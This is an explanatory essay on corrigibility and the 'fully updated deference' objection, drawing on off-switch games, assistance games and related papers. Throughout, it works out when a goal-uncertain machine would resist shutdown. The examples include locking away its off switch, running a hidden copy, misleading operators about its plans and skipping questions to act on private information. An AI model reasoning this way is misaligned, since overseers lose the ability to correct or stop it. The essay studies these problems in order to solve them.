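# The problem of fully updated deference, and why an agent with many factors in its utility function may optimise only some of them

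## Why build a machine that is unsure of its own goal?

The problem of fully updated deference is an objection to one plan for keeping powerful AI systems under human control. In this plan, designers leave a machine unsure of its own goal, hoping it will then accept correction from people who know more about that goal than it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. Both the plan and the objection treat the machine as an agent in the sense of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, so the argument depends on what the machine stands to gain or lose by its own measure of success.

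### Utility functions and factors

That measure is a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. The agent picks the option with the highest expected score, which is the average of the option's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The separate things a utility function depends on are called its factors.

A tenant is choosing between two flats and scores each out of 5 for quiet and out of 5 for daylight, then adds the two scores. The first flat gets 3 for each, a total of 6. The second gets 5 for daylight and 4 for quiet, but a bar may open downstairs, which would cut its score for quiet to 0. Its total is therefore 9 without the bar and 5 with it. If the tenant thinks the bar has a 50% chance of opening, the second flat's expected score is ½ × 9 + ½ × 5 = 7, which is higher than the first flat's. If the tenant puts the chance at 80%, the expected score is 0.2 × 9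 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, and the first flat scores higher. The choice changes because the tenant's beliefs about the world differ, even though the tenant's tastes are the same.

A utility function can multiply its factors instead of adding them. A tenant who did this would score the second flat at 5 × 0 = 0 once the bar opened, so no amount of daylight would make up for the noise.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces this way of thinking back to Aristotle, who held that people take their ends as given and deliberate about the means. Antoine Arnauld, a seventeenth-century theologian, extended this to uncertain outcomes by proposing that people act to maximise expected value. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with utility as the measure of value. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain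 consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. AI researchers adopted this idea in what Russell calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds actions that can be expected to achieve it.

### Why a machine with a fixed goal would avoid shutdown

The standard model runs into trouble once a machine is capable enough to affect whether people can switch it off. Suppose that a machine scores outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. It expects a score of v if it keeps running and a lower score, s, if it does not, and it gives probability p to people pressing the off switch. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 − p)v + ps. Disabling the switch, at a cost of k, is worth v − k. Disabling wins whenever

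p(v − s) > k.

If a machine will produce 1,000 paperclips if it runs and 100 if it is shut down, and the chance of shutdown is 10%, it does better to disable its off switch whenever doing so uses up fewer than 90 paperclips. This result doesn't depend on the machine having a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports Russell's line on this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

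Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that almost any utility function, not just one that counts paperclips, gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown and changes to its goal. If programmers rewrite the paperclip machine to make staples, the world will hold fewer paperclips, which is a loss by the machine's current goal. This is true even if the machine knows that its programmers meant staples all along, because its utility function counts only paperclips. Knowing what they meant does, however, give it a reason to deceive them about what it is doing.

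An obvious fix is to reward the machine for shutting down when people press the button. Soares and colleagues proved, in a simple model, that the size of this reward matters. If it is too small, the machine will try to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the machine will have a reason to get the button pressed, if necessary by frightening its programmers. They also doubt that penalties for deception would help, because the machine would have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the programmers' definition of "deception".

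### Sovereign or corrigible

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two aims that designers can choose between in response to this.

Designers can try to aim the machine so well that nobody needs to stop it. Alexander calls such a machine a sovereign. (The term is older: the online *Superintelligence reading group*, which worked through a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, spent a week on "Oracles, genies and sovereigns".) A sovereign treats a command as information about what people want, and acts on it only for that reason. It would let people dismantle it only if the best version of those people wanted it to.

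Or designers can admit that they will get the goal wrong and build a machine that people can stop and redirect. The word for this is corrigibility: the property of accepting correction, change or shutdown by one's makers without resisting or manipulating them. Soares and colleagues ask at least four things of a corrigible machine:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
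- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other machines.

The second aim is attractive because it leaves room for mistakes. A sovereign has to be right before anyone switches it on, whereas designers of a corrigible machine can fail, in Alexander's example, ten thousand times and then perhaps build a sovereign. Nayebi (2026) similarly argues that corrigibility is the more neutral target, since it does not require anyone to specify all of human value first.

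But a corrigible machine, unlike a sovereign, is hard to reconcile with expected utility. A sovereign maximises its score, which happens to be the right one. A corrigible machine has to accept a lower score than it could have achieved, and the inequality above shows no reason for a machine with a fixed goal to do that.

### A goal in a sealed envelope

The proposal is to supply that reason by changing what the machine knows about its goal. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a designer who writes a utility function on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope and puts the envelope in a safe deposit box. The machine is told to maximise whatever is on the paper, but it may not look. It guesses paperclips and makes a few, the designer tells it that the paper doesn't mention paperclips, and it stops. It loses nothing by stopping, because its goal was always to maximise whatever is on the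 paper, and the designer knows what that is. Bostrom had used the same envelope in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014) to explain how a machine might learn values that nobody had written into it.

Each thing that might be on the paper is a candidate utility function. The meta-utility function is the rule that gives each candidate a probability and determines what evidence would change that probability. The prior is the set of probabilities the machine starts with. Yudkowsky's simplest case on Arbital has three candidates, each with a probability of one third. Its meta-utility function ties them to human behaviour: in the possible worlds where a candidate is the true one, people tend to act in ways that turn out fairly well by that candidate's standard.

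The uncertainty is useful only if the machine can learn more about its goal from evidence. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, it is a standard result that an agent that cannot learn more about its goal acts exactly as if its goal were the probability-weighted average of the candidates. That average is itself a fixed utility function, so a machine that maximises it has the usual reason to prevent its off switch from being used.

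Once people's behaviour is tied to the true goal, a protest is evidence about what that goal is. Suppose the machine assigns a 90% probability to paperclips being the true goal and 10% to staples. It thinks people would object to a heap of paperclips with probability 5% if the goal were paperclips and 90% if it were staples. If it makes the heap and people object, the weight on paperclips becomes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the weight on staples becomes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of paperclips therefore falls from 90% to 0.045/0.135, or one third. The paperclip machine of the previous section would have treated the same objection as an obstacle.

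Building a machine that is unsure of its own goal is meant to lead to deference, which means that the machine lets people's decisions override its own, including a decision to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* tries to work out when a machine would gain by deferring.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a machine that learns its values is older than the debate about deference. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent that holds a probability distribution over values and updates it as information comes in. Armstrong credits a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey with suggesting that machines could learn moral facts the same way they learn other facts. MIRI released *Corrigibility* on 18 October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and it went to a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January.

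Soares and colleagues considered uncertainty about the goal as a route to corrigibility and rejected it. They imagine designers who tell a machine to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and who expect to correct it by voicing their own dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain only about the details of the goal, so it does not treat objections to the goal itself as evidence that the goal is wrong. Soares and colleagues concede that the example is overly simple, but much of the later dispute is about whether real proposals avoid the same problem.

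*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, June 2016) gave the proposal its best-known mathematical form, which researchers now mostly call an assistance game. In this model, a machine tries to maximise a person's utility function, which only the person knows. The person and the machine start from the same prior, watch each other's actions and receive the same reward.

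Their example again involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She moves first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the robot knew only that every value of θ was equally likely, 90 paperclips would be worth 45 on average and the even split would be worth 50, so it would split. Now suppose that she makes two paperclips, and the robot infers from this only that θ is above one half. Its average estimate of θ rises to 0.75, so 90 paperclips are now worth 67.5 on average, more than the even split, which is still worth 50.

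She also has a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.52, so that she very slightly prefers paperclips. Counting only her own move, she does best by making two paperclips, which are worth 1.04 to her, while one of each is worth 1. But if the robot takes one of each as a sign that she is nearly indifferent, it will make an even split, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. She loses 0.04 on her own move and gains 3.2 from the robot's. The teaching and the learning both follow from the shared reward, so nobody has to program them separately.

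*The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four researchers, followed in November 2016. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) then described cases in which programmers' errors in setting up the uncertain goal remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Russell, one of the four, nevertheless made uncertainty the centre of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

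Yudkowsky's article is undated, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lists it as "n.d." Yudkowsky refers to the state of research "as of 2017", so at least that passage probably dates from then, after the two papers on assistance games and before Russell's book.

The conclusion of *The Off-Switch Game* had already raised a version of the difficulty he describes, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still includes it among the conditions on which deference depends. A machine that expects to learn its goal from people can resist shutdown, learn what they know, and then pursue the goal by itself. If it expects a better result, by its own measure, from doing this than from letting people switch it off, its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer, even before it has learned the goal.

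## Why would such a machine let people switch it off?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer this question with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value U might have. If U is negative, she is better off if the robot does nothing. Both players receive the same score, so the robot gains nothing from an action that is bad for her.

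The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it proposes to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least zero, and otherwise switches it off. The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ (delta), is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the other two options:

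Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Waiting is better than acting at once because it spares the human the cases where U is negative, and better than switching off because it keeps the cases where U is positive. Δ is the smaller of these two gains.

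### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the game with a hotel booking, and Neth (2025) goes through the arithmetic in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, a robot assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be any number from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so if Rob could only book or do nothing, it would book. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from avoiding the bookings she turns down, which have a probability of 40% and an average value of −20.

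Neth then makes Rob more confident. The value now lies anywhere from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by half a point.

The incentive shrinks in the same way for other kinds of belief. If Rob's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ (a measure of its spread), then Δ is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Halving the spread halves the incentive, and a robot that is certain has none. It is indifferent between acting and asking a perfectly rational human, and it would rather not ask anyone less reliable. If Rob knows that a booking is worth 10 to Alice, and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will turn it down by mistake, asking loses half a point on average.

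The result also depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. Alice's refusals are useful to Rob because they come when the booking is bad. Suppose instead that lightning trips Rob's switch 40% of the time, whatever the hotel is worth. In the case where booking is worth 10 on average, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob does better to book at once.

### Free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one about information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose that an agent has to choose between some actions and can first learn something at no cost. Good's theorem is that learning first is never worse, by the agent's own estimate, than choosing straight away. If there are two possible findings, A and B, then

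P(A) × (value of the best action given A) + P(B) × (value of the best action given B) ≥ value of the best action now.

This is because the agent can always ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. It changes its choice only if the new information makes another action look better. Alice's answer can change Rob's choice in this way. If Rob starts out 60% sure that she wants the hotel, her approval raises the expected value of booking from 10 to 30. Her refusal lowers it to −20, which makes doing nothing the better option.

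Neth doubts that real machines would meet the conditions of Good's theorem. One condition is that learning changes only the agent's beliefs, not its options or its utility function. Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and Rob could even have a reason to make her easier to please. Neth mentions this possibility but concentrates on two others.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theorists prefer rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows such a rule may refuse free evidence, because the evidence could mislead it into a bad choice and the rule gives that outcome extra weight. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also prefer not to have such evidence. Designers might have good reasons to build agents like these, since many people are cautious in this way and may want their machines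 to be cautious too.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as the machine in the paperclips-and-staples calculation did. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Any physical machine can also malfunction. A machine that recognises this will give some probability to updating wrongly, and in some situations it will then maximise expected utility by refusing information.

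Neth shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often they would. Neth answers this worry by arguing that a single failure could do permanent damage, and that anyone who promises "provably beneficial" machines has to show that failures are rare.

### When the answer is wrong

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

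To study cases in between, they use a human who is more likely to make a mistake when less is at stake. She lets the robot go ahead with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she never makes a mistake, and when β is very large she might as well toss a coin.

In a simplified version of the hotel case, Rob thinks there is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth 30 to Alice and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. As before, booking is worth 10 and asking a perfectly rational Alice is worth 18. If β is 10, she approves the good booking 95% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and asking is worth about 16.2. If β is 40, she approves them 68% and 38% of the time, and asking is worth only about 9.2, so Rob does better to book without asking.

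Theorem 2 of the paper gives the general rule for a robot whose belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U. A correction occurs when the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random. Deference is worthwhile when the robot is unsure enough, and the human responsive enough, to make up for that loss. In the toddler's case, σ and responsiveness are both small, so the car should keep control.

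Designers can make a robot more deferential by making it less sure what people want, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a robot that serves customers with varying tastes. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty raised Δ, its incentive to defer, but reduced its usefulness, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what people want cannot work out which action to propose.

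Errors can also arise between the human's preference and the robot's reading of it. Neth points out that the line may be noisy, or that Alice may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Suppose that, with probability ε, her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. In the case where Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, it expects to get 45 when she wants the hotel and approves it, and to lose 5 when she doesn't want it but approves it anyway. Deferring is then worth

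0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob has no incentive to ask once the error rate ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, which matches Neth's figure. When Rob is only 60% sure, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so he keeps asking until the error rate reaches about 31%. For any error rate above zero, Rob stops asking if he is confident enough.

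This is consistent with Good's theorem, whose conditions Rob meets, because the theorem is about learning, and deferring also requires Rob to do what Alice tells it. Suppose ε is 2% and she says no. By Bayes' rule, there is now about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel after all, and booking it is still worth about 2.8 on average. Averaged over both possible answers, listening to her and then booking regardless would be worth 40, while deferring is worth about 39.7. The original game doesn't separate listening from deferring, because with perfectly reliable answers both lead Rob to the same choice.

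With a 2% error rate, Rob gains only about 0.3 points out of 40 by not asking, so a small bonus for asking would reverse its choice. But even if Alice never made a mistake, Rob would stop asking if each question took away more than half a point. These amounts are also Rob's own estimates. Neth imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, an example borrowed from Russell. If Rob is confident that people would accept this, it may expect to lose very little by going ahead without asking, and nobody can undo the result if it is wrong. Whether Rob asks therefore depends on its prior, which is presumably as hard for designers to get right as the goal itself.

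### When the machine knows something that people don't

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human knows the exact value of U, and therefore everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption, but the human is still rational and still shares a score with the robot.

Its main example is about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant writes some code to delete the files. The code is equally likely to suit the older system or the newer one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

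| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 expects the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she says no. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. The average result is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she says yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75. The best available plan therefore has a perfectly cooperative machine sometimes bypass the off switch.

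An assistant can defer less to a person who is better informed. In another version of the game there are three equally likely systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely kinds of code. Running code A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three systems, and running code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best by always asking, which is worth 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, always asking is worth 7/6, but running code A without asking and asking only about code B is worth 4/3.

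If the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring to her is an optimal plan. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that told the person which code it had written could leave every decision to her. She would say yes in the two cases worth +3 and +5, for an average of 2, the highest any plan can achieve. When communication is limited, though, letting the machine send more messages can lead it to defer less.

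When the assistant in these examples skips the question, the person is better off by the shared score, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. But the score may leave out some of what she cares about, and a machine that avoids shutdown to raise the score could then be acting against her. It is also unclear how often real situations have payoffs like these.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a case in which the person does lose out. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this. She puts the chance that the shelf is unsound at 30%, so she expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it if the robot asked.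 Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would take the question as a warning. The robot assigns a 50% chance to her being the kind of operator who would then stop it. Asking would therefore avoid a loss of 420 on average, against a penalty of 100 for asking. Part of the trouble is that the robot in Tong's game cannot call off the grab, whereas the robot in the original game could. But the example does show that a willingness to ask is of little use if the person doesn't know what the question means.

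In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) had earlier extended the off-switch game to many steps and trained two language models to play it. However, their agent learns from rewards when to defer, rather than deferring because it is unsure what the person wants.

### How far researchers have solved assistance games

The off-switch game is simple enough to solve by hand. Most assistance games are much harder, because the machine's plan has to account for what it might learn later as well as what it believes now. Until recently, researchers had mostly solved games with around ten possible goals or fewer.

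In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. It is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. A person has a blueprint of a house, and an AI assistant tries to help build it without seeing the blueprint. Both get a point for each correct move and lose one for each wrong move.

A standard reinforcement learning method, which adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing a move. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to work out which moves are likely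 to help.

Working with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's building moves from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. Sixteen real participants then built houses with different helpers and rated each helper's usefulness out of 5. The average ratings were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human.

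The assistant also responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Uncertainty about the goal should produce this behaviour, since the assistant treated the person's action as evidence about the blueprint. But the game has no off switch, so the experiment did not test whether the assistant would accept shutdown. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own moves. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. They leave language models to future work, but sketch a version in which the moves are chat messages.

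Two papers from July 2026 address how hard these games are to solve in principle. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. The person's preference can change from round to round. The assistant sees what she does, responds, and then sees their shared reward. They have to learn what her actions should mean. With only ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of strategies.

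Their method avoids searching through all of these pairs by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu. The menu lists a response to each action the person might take, and she picks the option that best suits her preference. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already long, and efficient methods exist for problems with this property. Over many rounds, the method guarantees an average reward of at least roughly 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. They leave open what happens when the person's preference stays fixed over a long interaction, or when the assistant has private information of its own.

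Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, instead look for games that are easy to solve exactly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a "wide" shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants the wide shape and places her block at the side. An ordinary goal-inferring robot assumes that she is just building, not trying to tell it anything. On that assumption, someone who wanted the wide shape would always place her block at the side, and someone who wanted the tall shape would do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, its updated probability is 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 20% rises to only one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong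 shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, the person can do nothing to prevent this mistake.

The robot can solve this by assuming that she chooses her move with its response in mind. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have put her block on top without losing anything, and the robot would have been sure to finish the job correctly. Placing the block at the side therefore clearly shows that she wants the wide shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and sending the signal leaves the person no worse off. Computing the solution then takes about as much work as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

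Their proof assumes perfectly rational players, and assistance games in general remain intractable. They also use "corrigible" more narrowly than Soares and colleagues do, to mean that the person can steer the robot to the right goal from any starting belief. The robot in their example doesn't have to accept shutdown, and after a single block it is certain of what the person wants. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain has nothing to gain from deferring.

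## How does the prospect of learning undo this deference?

The robot in the off-switch game makes one choice, and then the game ends. Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine that keeps running and plans on the basis that it can go on learning what people want.

The Arbital article first shows how a machine unsure of its goal could come to accept shutdown, then gives the machine one more option.

### Five policies

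Suppose a machine is landscaping a large park. It thinks the owners want the whole park to be a forest, a lake or a meadow, and it gives each candidate a probability of one third. The example follows two assumptions in the article. First, no single outcome comes close to the best for all three candidates, because the same hectare can't be both trees and water. Second, the owners know which candidate is true and would pursue it fairly well if left to themselves, although they have only spades and the machine has diggers.

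The machine starts planting trees, and the owners run for its off switch. Since they know what they want, the machine concludes that it isn't a forest. The lake and the meadow now have a probability of 50% each, and the machine compares five policies:

1. Go on planting trees.
2. Dig a lake.
3. Sow a meadow.
4. Bring about whichever outcome has the highest average score across the lake and the meadow.
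5. Shut down and leave the park to the owners.

Planting trees is now pointless. Digging a lake over the whole park has an average score of its own, and so does sowing a meadow, so neither can beat the outcome with the highest average. The machine therefore has to choose between that outcome and shutting down. Yudkowsky writes the condition for shutting down as

½U₂(x) + ½U₃(x) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃).

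U₂ and U₃ are the two remaining candidates, and x is the outcome with the highest average score. The outcomes v₂ and v₃ are what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃, respectively, were the true candidate. The machine has to choose x without knowing which candidate is true. People know, so they would act differently in the two cases.

The condition is easier to use on a scale where 1 is the best result the machine could achieve under the true candidate if it knew which one that was. On this scale, let c be the expected value of acting now on the best compromise, and h the expected value of leaving matters to people. The machine shuts down if h > c.

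If the park's score is the share of it that has the right landscape, c is 0.5. The machine can get this by making half the park a lake and half a meadow, or by guessing, with an even chance of being right. If the owners would landscape 60% of the park with their spades, h is 0.6, so the machine shuts down, even though it could do far more than they can.

If there are more candidate goals, people can be much less capable than this and still win the comparison. With 100 equally likely goals, each worthless by the standard of the others, c is only 0.01. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that real uncertainty would look more like this, since there are a million different things people could want. How low c falls depends on which compromises the machine can make.

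The machine also has to believe that people will achieve its candidate goals reasonably well. Yudkowsky describes a machine that is unsure only whether its goal is paperclips or staples. People would probably never fill the universe with either, so h is close to zero, and the machine does better to make half paperclips and half staples. One way to raise h is to have the machine assume from the start that its true goal is close to whatever its operators' behaviour tends to maximise.

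*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a similar case for deference without the candidates. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so a machine that would otherwise have stayed on may prefer to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to.

Thorstad is replying to Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent that expects better results from staying on will stop people from pressing its shutdown button. The theorem leaves out what the agent might learn from a request to shut down, and Thorstad is right that this can change the agent's preference for staying on. But the request is mainly evidence against what the agent is doing at the time. The landscaping machine could respond by putting down its saplings and staying on, and Thorstad doesn't consider what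 it might do after that.

### A sixth policy

Yudkowsky objects that the machine could instead avoid being shut down, gather as much evidence as it can about which candidate is true, and then optimise for what it has learned. In the park, it could lock the cabin that houses its off switch, watch where the owners start digging, and finish the job with its diggers.

Call the expected value of this policy q. The machine now defers only if h is greater than both c and q.

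Suppose the machine in the park example expects to identify the right landscape with probability r, and loses nothing by resisting and learning. It will then landscape the whole park, correctly with probability r, so q = r. If it expects to learn nothing, r is 0.5 and q is no better than c. The machine keeps deferring until r exceeds 0.6.

Weak evidence is enough to get the machine past that point. Suppose it can listen to its owners' remarks, each of which independently points to the right landscape only 60% of the time. If it hears one remark and follows it, q is 0.6, and it is indifferent between resisting and shutting down. If it follows the majority of three remarks, it is right 64.8% of the time. With five remarks this rises to about 68%, and with 101 to about 98%.

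The owners' advantage over the machine is that they know what they want, while the machine can do more. Once the machine learns what they want, only its own advantage remains, which is why h can be well above c but still below q.

A machine's deference can therefore also depend on how weak it is. A machine with one small shovel might get less done than the owners could, even if it knew exactly what they wanted. On the scale used here, h would then be above 1, and no amount of learning would make resistance worthwhile. The same machine might stop deferring if someone gave it a digger. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore about sufficiently intelligent machines, which he expects to resist much as machines with a fixed goal would.

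Good's theorem, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used to argue for deference, now counts against it. If the machine loses nothing by resisting and learning, it can learn first and still choose any of its original options, including handing the park over to the owners. Learning first is therefore at least as good as acting now or shutting down now, so q can't be lower than c or h. As Neth notes, deferring takes options away, and shutdown takes away nearly all of them.

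A machine that compares these values will therefore shut down only if it would lose something by resisting or learning. If a fight with the owners would wreck a tenth of the park, q is about r − 0.1 and the machine must expect to be right more than 70% of the time before it resists. Yudkowsky allows that a machine may avoid conflict if it expects people to get close enough to its own best result that fighting would lose more than it gained. If the owners had their own diggers and could landscape 95% of the park, the machine would do better to let them do it, even if it could learn their wishes perfectly.

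But a machine could resist without a fight. Yudkowsky notes that it could let people switch off its original hardware while a hidden copy kept running elsewhere. It might also convince them that its plans met their standards better than they really did. A machine that could easily do either would have little reason to give up the benefit of learning.

### Why the resistance starts before the learning

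q affects the machine's choice before it has learned anything. When the owners run for the switch, the machine still assigns equal probability to the lake and the meadow. If it compared only what it could achieve today, it would shut down, because c is 0.5 and h is 0.6. But if it expects to be right 80% of the time after watching the owners for a month, it compares 0.8 with 0.6 and resists now, because it can't watch them if they switch it off today.

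Yudkowsky bases this on the fact that a Bayesian agent can't expect its own beliefs to move in a known direction. If it knew that next month's evidence would make the lake more likely, it would already think the lake more likely. The landscaping machine can't predict which landscape it will come to favour, but it can predict that, whichever that is, it will then prefer to do the work itself. This gives it a reason to act on that preference today. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that reasoned as well as a very capable human could work this out, and that even a machine below the human level might.

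Planning ahead can defeat an off switch even if the machine always obeys it. Carey shows this in a small game. A machine can take a safe action, worth 1 to a person, or a risky one, equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. It then takes the risky action whatever she tells it. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can make up in the other cases.

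Carey then programs the machine to shut down whenever it is in a state with a working button and she tells it to. She can now order the safe action first and a shutdown if the machine disobeys, which is worth 0.9 to her on average. But when Carey adds a route around the state with the button, the faulty machine takes it, because it predicts that she might order a shutdown and would treat that order as a mistake. She can then expect a loss again. Carey's machine resists because of an error that evidence can't correct, whereas Yudkowsky's resists because it expects to learn. In both cases the machine acts before anyone has pressed the button, so a rule about what it must do afterwards doesn't prevent the resistance.

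### What happens to the uncertainty that is left

The landscaping machine could listen to the owners for ever and never be quite certain what they want. Russell, in an exchange with Yudkowsky on Astral Codex Ten, describes a machine that starts from a weak prior and acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more while it gradually narrows down people's preferences. Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. A machine at this point is fully updated.

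In the park, suppose that listening to each remark delays the work and lowers the park's value by 0.005, or half a percent. If the machine has to decide in advance how many remarks to hear, its best choice is 23. Two more would raise its chance of being right by slightly less than the 0.01 lost to delay. After 23 remarks, it will choose the right landscape about 84% of the time, and q is about 0.72 after subtracting the loss from delay. This is still higher than the 0.6 it would get by shutting down, although it expects to be wrong about one time in six.

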